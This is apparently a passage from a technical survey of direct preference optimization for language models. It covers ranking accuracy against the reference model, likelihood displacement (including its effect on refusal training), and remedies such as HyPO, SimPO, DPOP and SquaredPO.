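$$\text{odds}^* = e^{-c}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum if its labels reflect the true split among raters. For a margin $m$, the expected loss on the pair is then $-a\log\sigma(m) - (1-a)\log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = a$.

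The optimum therefore starts from the reference model's odds and multiplies them by a factor that depends on how far raters agree. In the worked pair, the reference model favors the loser by about 22,000 to 1. If 70% of raters prefer the winner and beta is 0.1, the factor is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800, so the optimum still makes the loser 4.6 times as likely as the winner. With 75% agreement, the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the winner becomes 2.7 times as likely as the loser. The ranking flips when the agreement rate $a$ exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 73.1% here.

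A smaller beta makes it easier to correct a wrong ranking. At a beta of 0.05, 70% agreement among raters would be more than enough, whereas at 0.5 the optimum would rank the winner first only if more than 99.3% of raters preferred it.

### How low the loss must fall

Chen and colleagues also worked out what the loss on a pair reveals about its ranking. Write $\Delta$ for the policy's log-ratio in favour of the winner. The DPO loss on the pair is

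$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta + c)\big)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when $\Delta \ge 0$. The loss falls as $\Delta$ rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

For the worked pair, this threshold is 0.313. Training has lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.403, about three quarters of the way to the threshold. That would look like a success on a loss curve, but the pair still counts as wrong because its loss is above the threshold.

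The threshold drops quickly as the reference model's error grows. With beta at 0.1:

| Log-ratio for the loser, $c$ | Rater agreement needed at the optimum | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.644 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

Log-ratios of this size are common because each one is a sum over every token. In the hardest HH-RLHF training pair that Chen and colleagues print, $c$ is 457.6. A user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The winner is a long paragraph of further advice, and the loser is "You're welcome." With beta at 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the paragraph became the more probable reply. At the best checkpoint, the loss averaged 3.05, up from a starting value of 0.693, so training had moved this pair in the wrong direction.

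Reversing the model's ranking of this pair is probably not desirable. The model would have to assign a specific paragraph of over a hundred words a higher probability than a stock phrase of a few tokens, and a model can be very likely to give further advice without assigning a high probability to any exact wording of it. Chen and colleagues note that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, so length probably explains many of the wrong raw rankings here too.

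Pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly are far easier to get right. Any loss below 0.693 means that training has widened the likelihood gap in the winner's favour, so the order stays correct. This is why the pairs that a DPO policy ranks correctly are mostly those that its reference model ranked correctly.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, has a similar limit. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared penalty that is zero when the log-ratio has moved by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting. Chen and colleagues show that if $c$ is larger than this target, a pair with zero loss is always ranked wrongly. For zero loss to mean a correct ranking in the worked pair, $\tau$ would have to be below 0.05.

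### Why training stops before the flip

When a dataset has only one label per pair, no label contradicts the winner, and the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling however high the log-ratio rises. Long enough training should therefore flip every wrongly ranked pair that the model can fit, but training rarely runs that long.

DPO's update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This weight starts at 0.5. In the worked pair, it has dropped to 0.33 and would be 0.27 when the ranking flips. For a pair with $c = 50$, it would be 0.0067 at the flip, about 1/75 of its initial value. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction, because the update shrinks once the policy has improved on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly.

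Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solved the equation for a single pair trained in isolation. Let $u = e^{\beta(\Delta + c)}$, which is 1 at the start. Then, with time $t$ in suitable units,

$$u + \log u = \beta^2 t + 1$$

The log-ratio therefore grows only with the logarithm of training time. By this equation, a pair with $c = 50$ takes about 56 times as long to flip as one with $c = 10$, and a pair with $c = 100$ about 8,100 times as long. Real training updates all pairs through shared parameters, so these ratios are only a rough guide. Xu and colleagues had to fit a constant to match the equation to full training runs.

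Developers train for much less time than that. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss after one pass through the data.

Xu and colleagues show that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the log-ratio settles $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ above its starting point instead of growing forever. With 25% of labels flipped and $\beta = 0.1$, the increase is 11.0, the same change that the optimum formula gives for 75% agreement.

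### Observed and idealised accuracy

The optimum formula gives the accuracy that a perfectly trained policy would have, which Chen and colleagues call the idealised ranking accuracy. Calculating it requires the share of raters who preferred each response, so they used the Alpaca Farm pairs, which have four raters each. They did not know beta for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum of the resulting accuracies.

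| Model | Observed, raw | Idealised, raw | Observed, per token | Idealised, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

The gap between observed accuracy and median idealised accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call this the alignment gap and argue that it arises because the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting the reference model's errors.

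The idealised figures are less reliable than they look because four raters give only a crude estimate of how much people in general agree. If 70% of people prefer a response, four random raters will all choose it 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as about 99.9% agreement, to avoid dividing by zero. With beta at 0.1, that adds 69 to the log-ratio, whereas the true 70% would add only 8.5.

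The raw figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Idealised accuracy can only fall as beta rises, so the minimum must occur at a beta of 10, where even a unanimous vote only doubles the winner's odds. Zephyr ranked 41.5% of these pairs correctly before DPO, so a minimum of 90% would require almost half of all pairs to have a loser that was more likely than the winner but less than twice as likely. This is implausible for whole responses, whose log-ratios often reach tens of units. The problem does not affect the observed accuracies, but the 57-point gap for Zephyr is probably too large.

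### Is a wrong ranking a failure?

A policy can rank a pair wrongly because training stopped too early or because the optimum itself ranks the pair wrongly. Only the first is a failure to optimize the objective. When raters agree only weakly, the KL penalty is meant to preserve the reference model's ranking. DPO measures the change from the reference model, and for the worked pair that change favored the preferred response.

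Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take a more critical view. They argue that the derivation of DPO rests on an unstated assumption, that the RLHF optimum gives every winner a higher probability than its loser. This holds only if, for every pair,

$$c < \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

This is the same condition as $a > \sigma(\beta c)$, written in terms of rewards. The worked pair meets it at 75% agreement but not at 70%.

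Where the condition fails, Yang and colleagues describe an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model but still rank the loser first. A policy with a log-ratio between $-c$ and zero is in this space. The policy in the worked example is there, with a log-ratio of −3. DPO's updates weaken as the log-ratio rises towards zero, so a policy can remain in this space while its loss keeps falling, and the problem is not visible in the loss curve.

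The paper's main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair meets the condition. To show that the equivalence fails when some pair does not, the proof starts from the RLHF optimum and shows that raising the winner's probability slightly lowers the DPO loss. But this step assumes that every label favours the winner, and with such labels the same change also lowers the loss on pairs that meet the condition. For the worked pair with 75% agreement, the RLHF optimum has a loss of 0.288 and a policy with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127, so the RLHF optimum does not minimise the DPO loss here either.

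If the labels instead reflect the true split, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, even where the condition fails and that optimum ranks the pair wrongly. With 70% agreement, the RLHF optimum leaves the loser 4.6 times as likely as the winner and has an expected DPO loss of 0.611. Making the two responses equally likely raises that loss to 0.613. Whether the two methods differ therefore depends on whether the labels record disagreement, not on whether the reference model is good enough. The condition is still useful for identifying the pairs on which a perfect optimum would rank the loser first.

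Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of pairs fail the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with beta at 0.1, on a version of UltraFeedback relabelled by a reward model. That would put idealised accuracy at 54.5%, far below Chen and colleagues' 99%.

This estimate probably errs in the other direction. The average reward difference, divided by beta, was only 0.20, which implies a difference of 0.02 and a 50.5% to 49.5% split among raters. The difference is probably this small because the reward model's scores span a narrow range that does not match the Bradley-Terry scale. The reference model's log-ratios, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 46.7. If they follow a bell curve and 75% of raters agree on every pair, the optimum would rank roughly 63% of pairs correctly. Accuracies in the fifties would then be much closer to the optimum than the alignment gap suggests.

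Some wrong rankings are caused by neither the reference model nor the KL penalty. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reference model that makes all three equally likely. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, and raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. After DPO, the best response had become the least likely, at 21%, and the average reward had dropped from 1 to 0.895. This result depended on how often the data compared each pair, and with ten comparisons of every pair, DPO raised the average reward. A language model has billions of parameters, but all responses share them, so a milder version of the same conflict is possible.

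### Results on newer models

No one seems to have repeated Chen and colleagues' full survey on newer models. The closest results come from Yuan and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. After DPO, the policy ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly by raw likelihood, consistent with the earlier finding of accuracies below 60%. They do not report how many wrongly ranked pairs the training corrected.

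A better reference model helps only somewhat. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B as reference models: pretrained, supervised fine-tuned, and preference-trained with SimPO. The stronger models ranked more pairs correctly, but even the SimPO model ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs wrongly.

One result suggests that training can improve likelihood rankings when the data contain more than isolated pairs. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that all the methods it covers that train on ranked lists of responses improved the correlation between the model's ranking and the target ranking, on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 8 billion parameters. The comparison was with models before alignment, which have no implicit reward of their own, so the ranking presumably used some form of likelihood. However, correlation can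 rise without many wrongly ranked pairs being corrected.

### Weakening the reference term

If the reference model's log-ratio makes a wrong ranking hard to correct, one response is to reduce its weight in the loss. Chen and colleagues multiplied the log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 2, mainly to study how ranking accuracy relates to win rate. A factor of 0.5 raises the loss threshold for the worked pair from 0.313 to 0.474, which makes a correct ranking easier to reach.

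HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, weakens the term only where the reference model is wrong. It uses the ordinary DPO loss on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. On the others, it treats the reference model as neutral by setting $c$ to zero, which raises the update weight for the worked policy from 0.33 to 0.57. In the same setting in which DPO reached 55.9%, HyPO reached 60.4%, a gain of 4.5 points from a change aimed at the raw ranking. In 55.9% of comparisons, a judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's.

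Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimization keeps the reference term but subtracts a margin inside the sigmoid, so the loss stays high until the winner is further ahead. The margin is a constant times $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) + 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. As written, this is about $10^{52}$ for the worked pair, so their code presumably uses probabilities on some other scale. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO.

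The difference was much larger when they deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then ran both methods on the rest. DPO's win rate was 17.2%, and their method's was 27.6%. This shows that DPO does worse with a bad reference model, but not that wrong rankings are the cause, since the fine-tuning also taught the model to write worse responses.

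They also tried setting $c$ to zero on wrongly ranked pairs, which is the core of HyPO. This reached only 23.9%, against 34.0% for their own method under the same judge. Yuan and colleagues' best results also relied on a reference model already trained with SimPO and an additional fixed margin. Without these two changes, HyPO kept about half of its advantage over DPO.

### Dropping the reference model

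SimPO trains without a reference model. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the policy's average log-likelihoods per token for the winner and the loser, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin. Beta no longer controls a KL penalty here and typically takes values between 2 and 10.

SimPO's loss contains no $c$, so a wrong order in the reference model no longer reduces the update. But SimPO trains the order of the per-token averages, which in the worked pair was already right before training. Only the raw order was wrong. SimPO would still push the two averages apart, and this might correct the raw order as a side effect, but the loss doesn't require it. Yuan and colleagues' SimPO-trained model ranked 45% of pairs wrongly by raw likelihood, which is consistent with this account.

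Whether dropping the reference model leads to better responses is unsettled. Yuan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback and report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
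| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

SimPO beats DPO in every row. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, its lead on the instruction-tuned Llama model was under one point, and DPO had the higher plain win rate. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found DPO slightly better on a different dataset, which paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. DPO averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks and SimPO averaged 62.4. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO scored 28.4.

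Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, because SimPO is sensitive to both its settings. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on pairs whose responses were close in quality. Lowering the target margin from 6 to 3 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 46.9%. The same change had almost no effect on pairs whose responses differed more clearly in quality. Fan and colleagues propose a loss with only one setting, which developers can determine from the distribution of score gaps before training.

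Without a reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to where it started. Xu and colleagues show that SimPO's margin, like DPO's on one-way labels, has no finite optimum. They treat every label as having a small chance of being wrong, which gives the margin a finite optimum. With that chance set to 5%, their method had the best average score among the methods they compared on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, for all three models they tried.

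Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong and that the reference model may be right to disagree with them. In those cases, DPO's weaker updates give some protection against the labelling errors, and a loss that pushes harder for the labelled order would reduce that protection.

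## When the winner's own likelihood falls

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on how far the winner's log-likelihood has moved relative to the loser's. Raising or lowering both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. In the worked pair, training ended at −118 for the winner and −115 for the loser, but a different run could have ended at −125 and −122:

| | Before training | Winner gains | Winner loses |
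|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's log-likelihood | −120 | −118 | −125 |
| Loser's log-likelihood | −110 | −115 | −122 |
| Winner's implicit reward | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Loser's implicit reward | 0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

One run made the winner 7.4 times as likely as before, while the other left it with less than 1% of its original probability. Raw likelihood, likelihood per token and implicit reward each rank the pair the same way after both runs, so ranking accuracy can't distinguish the runs. A run that ended at −108 and −105 would also have the same loss, although it would make the loser 148 times as likely as before, which would matter if the loser were unsafe.

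Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-likelihood of the winners. Several groups had already observed this, and Razin and colleagues asked which responses gained the lost probability. They call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

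### What one update does

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, that is, the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters raises each one fastest. A DPO step on the pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derive in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, the log-likelihoods then change by

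$$\Delta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size and beta. The gap between them grows by $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the winner falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. For this to happen, the gradients must point in similar directions and the loser's must be longer. If their lengths are 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the winner falls by $0.2C$ and the loser by $2.8C$. Yuan and colleagues often found the loser's gradient to be the longer one.

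Tokens that the two responses share are one reason for the overlap. Suppose the responses differ in a single word. Before that word, they have the same tokens in the same context, so the upward push on the winner and the downward push on the loser cancel. At the differing word, the winner's likelihood rises. After it, the tokens are the same but the contexts differ. Yuan and colleagues assume that each of these later tokens is at least as probable after the winner's word as after the loser's. Training pushes harder on a token where the model gives it a lower probability, so the downward push from the loser outweighs the upward push from the winner.

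Suppose the model chooses between only two words at each position, and the two words where the responses differ start out equally likely. If the model gives a shared token a probability of 0.9 in the winner and 0.6 in the loser, then by the paper's formula the winner loses 0.06 on that token for every 1 it gains at the differing word. About 17 such tokens cancel the gain.

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements. The winner's log-likelihood rose when the two responses were just "Positive." and "Negative." It fell when both continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

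In ordinary responses, the fall is concentrated in a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compares token log-probabilities before and after DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. Most changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. One such token would be enough to explain the winner's drop of 5 in the worked pair.

### Where the lost probability goes

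Shared tokens cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it when each response was a single token. They trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

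This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' theorem that the winner's likelihood rises when responses are single tokens. But they assume that only the model's last layer learns, while Razin and colleagues also let the hidden embedding change. The hidden embedding is the vector that represents the text so far, and the model scores each possible next token by multiplying it with that token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the winner's token vector minus the loser's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and what remains can point in an unexpected direction.

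For example, suppose each token's vector were a single number, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the embedding by −1 − (−1.2) = 0.2. This raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2 and lowers "No" by 0.2 and "Never" by 0.24. "No" gains 0.04 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 0.44. In a real model the token vectors also move, which partly offsets the drop in the winner's score.

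Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way the winner's likelihood can fall, which they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down one response raises the score of every other response in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely response gains most. If three responses have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, one large step against the 5% response changes them to about 90%, 9% and 1%. If the winner is the 15% response, it loses probability even though the step was against a different response.

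DPO pushes the winner's likelihood up as well as pushing the loser's down. When each response is a single token and token scores can move independently, the side effects of these two pushes cancel exactly. In long responses, the pushes act in different contexts, so their side effects may not cancel. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO update can move probability to other outputs that were already highly probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms by experiment that probability moves to responses outside the dataset.

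*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces the squeeze to the updates that lower the loser's likelihood. Its remedy is to compute each update at slightly perturbed parameters. On GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, this raised the winners' probabilities and stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability.

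### A similarity score for pairs

Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces while reading the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the winner's likelihood. Computing it requires one pass over the dataset and no training.

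To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. For all the models tested, the winner's likelihood fell more in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall, although earlier work had suggested it as the cause.

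The score partly measures length, because almost all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer loser adds more positive terms to $H_w\cdot H_l$. Pairs with high scores often have losers longer than their winners, so Razin and colleagues normalised the score by length when they used it to filter data.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The filtering experiment used unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each prompt, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was the winner; otherwise, a reward model picked the winner.

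Although the training was meant only to teach refusal, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on test prompts were similar. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Picking the winner at random in these pairs gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drops.

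Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but above that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the winners also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Filtering may require discarding at least 85% of the pairs, which is a major drawback. The experiment also covers only one narrow task, on which a model starts with two similar responses to most prompts. It is still strong evidence of harm, because the refusal rate measures what the models wrote.

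Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep all the pairs but train on them in two ways. They use DPO where the difference between the two responses' ratings is large, and supervised fine-tuning on the winner where it is small. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fell below their threshold. They report better results than with DPO alone, and found that DPO worked worse on pairs with small rating differences. Displacement may be part of the reason, but their split does not isolate it, because labels are also less reliable when ratings are close, and two very different responses can have equal ratings.

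### Anchoring the winner

The most direct remedy is to penalise the fall itself. Pal and colleagues (2024) introduced DPO-Positive, or DPOP, in *Smaug*. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

where $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, $\rho_\theta$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero as long as the winner is at least as likely as it was before training. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the run in which the winner gains keeps its loss of 0.403. In the run in which the winner loses, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss rises to 1.95, well above the untrained model's 0.693.

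When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, DPO lowered the log-likelihoods of both winners and losers. DPOP raised the winners' log-likelihoods, as its penalty is designed to do, and so did other losses with an explicit term for the winner.

Better responses do not necessarily follow. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compares DPOP and DPO with an added SFT term against its own method, N-DPO. N-DPO penalises changes in the sum of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities. In the worked pair, that sum falls by 1.5% when the winner gains and 9.5% when it loses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, with the average change in points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets:

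| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPOP | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

DPOP protected the benchmark scores but removed the whole gain in win rate. One likely reason is that many of UltraFeedback's winners came from models weaker than Llama 3.1, so raising their likelihood teaches it to write worse. N-DPO kept the winners' likelihood about level and had the highest win rates. These comparisons come from N-DPO's developers, but they suggest that when the winners are mediocre, it is safer to keep their likelihood from falling than to raise it.

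*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) sorts other remedies by where they intervene. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) changes the model DPO starts from by extending supervised fine-tuning to the losers. This makes the losers more likely when DPO begins, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. According to the paper, sampling losers from the model itself should help for the same reason. That isn't a sufficient safeguard, because Razin and colleagues used responses generated by the models being trained, and those models still refused less often afterward.

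In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as the winner, the optimum of that version leaves the winner with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, changes the penalty by, in effect, dividing beta by the ratio of each response's current probability to its original one, so the penalty on a response strengthens as its probability falls.

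They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and measured win rates against the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline, but its responses were hardly better than those of the model it started from. At the beta of 0.01 used in these runs, a losing response whose log-likelihood falls by 5 adds 7.4 to the margin under SquaredPO and 0.05 under DPO. The SquaredPO loss on such a pair is already close to zero, so SquaredPO is probably stable partly because it trains the model less.

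### When a falling winner is harmless

The winner is only the better of two responses, and the model may be able to write something better than both. Suppose the reference model gives the winner and the loser 10% each and all other responses 80%, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2 respectively. With beta at 1, the optimal RLHF policy gives the winner 4.3%, the loser 1.6% and the others 94.1%. The winner loses more than half its probability, and the average response improves. But DPO's loss contains no information about the other responses, so it doesn't direct the lost probability to the better ones.

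Some decline is expected even without better alternatives. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) made in *From r to Q*. If supervised fine-tuning on the winners has made them typical samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

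Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average or leaves it unchanged. *MaPPO* overstates the case by presenting the fall as inevitable. Raters choose winners for being better than losers, so winners are not random samples, and a policy can raise their likelihood while lowering that of the losers by more. It can also memorise the winners in its training set.

Results on general chat fit the view that displacement is often benign. On Llama 3.1, DPO lowered the winners' likelihood but raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.8% to 21.7%, although the plain win rate fell by about a point. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, the winners' probability had already fallen after one training pass, when the win rate was still 51.8%. Of the winners whose probability fell in that pass, 99.6% fell again in each of the next three, and the win rate collapsed. The continued fall in probability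 accompanied overtraining, but that does not show that it caused the collapse.

A fall in the winner's likelihood is riskier when few responses are acceptable. For a chat prompt, the lost probability can move to many other good answers, but a mathematics problem has few correct ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. Refusals are similarly vulnerable because many of the responses that could replace a refusal comply with the request.

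### What to log besides accuracy

A validation run should record the average log-ratio to the reference model separately for winners and losers. In the worked pair, this distinguishes 2 and −5 from −5 and −12. The share of winners whose likelihood has fallen is also useful, because a few large changes can dominate an average. So is the lowest token log-ratio in each response.

Whether a decline in the winner's reward counts as displacement depends on the starting point used for comparison. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, reports that under DPO the winner's implicit reward declined after step 1,000 and ended near +2, while the loser's ended near −25. The paper calls the winner's decline displacement, but a positive implicit reward means the winner was still more likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues' definition compares the end of training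 with the start, so by that definition no displacement had occurred.

Responses sampled from the reference model before training give a baseline for the expected decline. If the average log-likelihood of the winners has fallen by 5 and that of these samples, at similar lengths, has fallen by 15, the policy has moved toward the winners relative to its old output. If the winners have fallen by more than the samples, training has moved the policy away from what raters preferred. This comparison doesn't show which responses became more likely, so researchers should also sample new responses at each checkpoint and score them on the behaviour the training is meant to change, such as refusal rate or the share of correct answers.

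## Held-out ranking and the quality of a directly trained policy

People who train with DPO want a policy that writes well, but they often choose its settings by how accurately it ranks held-out pairs. The argument for doing so depends on three premises. The first is that held-out accuracy shows what the model has learned about raters' preferences on pairs of that kind. The second is that what it has learned carries over to the responses the policy itself would write. The third is that the policy tends to write the responses it scores highly. The evidence for each premise is weaker than for the one before.

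### What a good score reflects

Implicit-reward accuracy is a fair measure of what DPO has learned when it is tested on new pairs from the training source. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares DPO policies with explicit reward models trained on the same data, across three datasets and three base models. The explicit model was more accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset in 52% of runs, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally accurate.

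Held-out accuracy does not show which features of the responses a model relied on. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, then tested how well the length of a sampled response predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more in policies that stayed close to the reference model. A model that has mostly learned to favour longer answers can still do well on held-out pairs, because raters' preference for length affects those labels too.

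Accuracy can also stop improving before the policy does. He and colleagues trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of HH-RLHF and tuned each method separately at each size. Accuracy on held-out pairs levelled off at around half the data while win rate kept rising, so accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit of the second half of the labels.

### Responses outside the dataset

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, unlike the policy's own responses. When explicit and implicit reward models ranked pairs from other datasets, the explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of runs. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. In the test closest to a policy's own situation, the researchers kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but replaced the responses with new ones from two Llama 3 models, and the implicit model again did worse.

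Razin and colleagues explain this with a simplified case. Suppose every response is a single token and training changes only the token vectors $u$ in the model's last layer. If $h$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt, then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = (u_{y_w} - u_{y_l})\cdot h$$

A DPO step on this pair therefore changes only the vectors of the winner and the loser. Two tokens that never appear in the training data keep their original vectors, so their implicit rewards stay equal whatever the tokens mean, and accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. An explicit reward model scores the embedding of the whole response, so it can rank unseen tokens correctly if their embeddings resemble those of the training responses.

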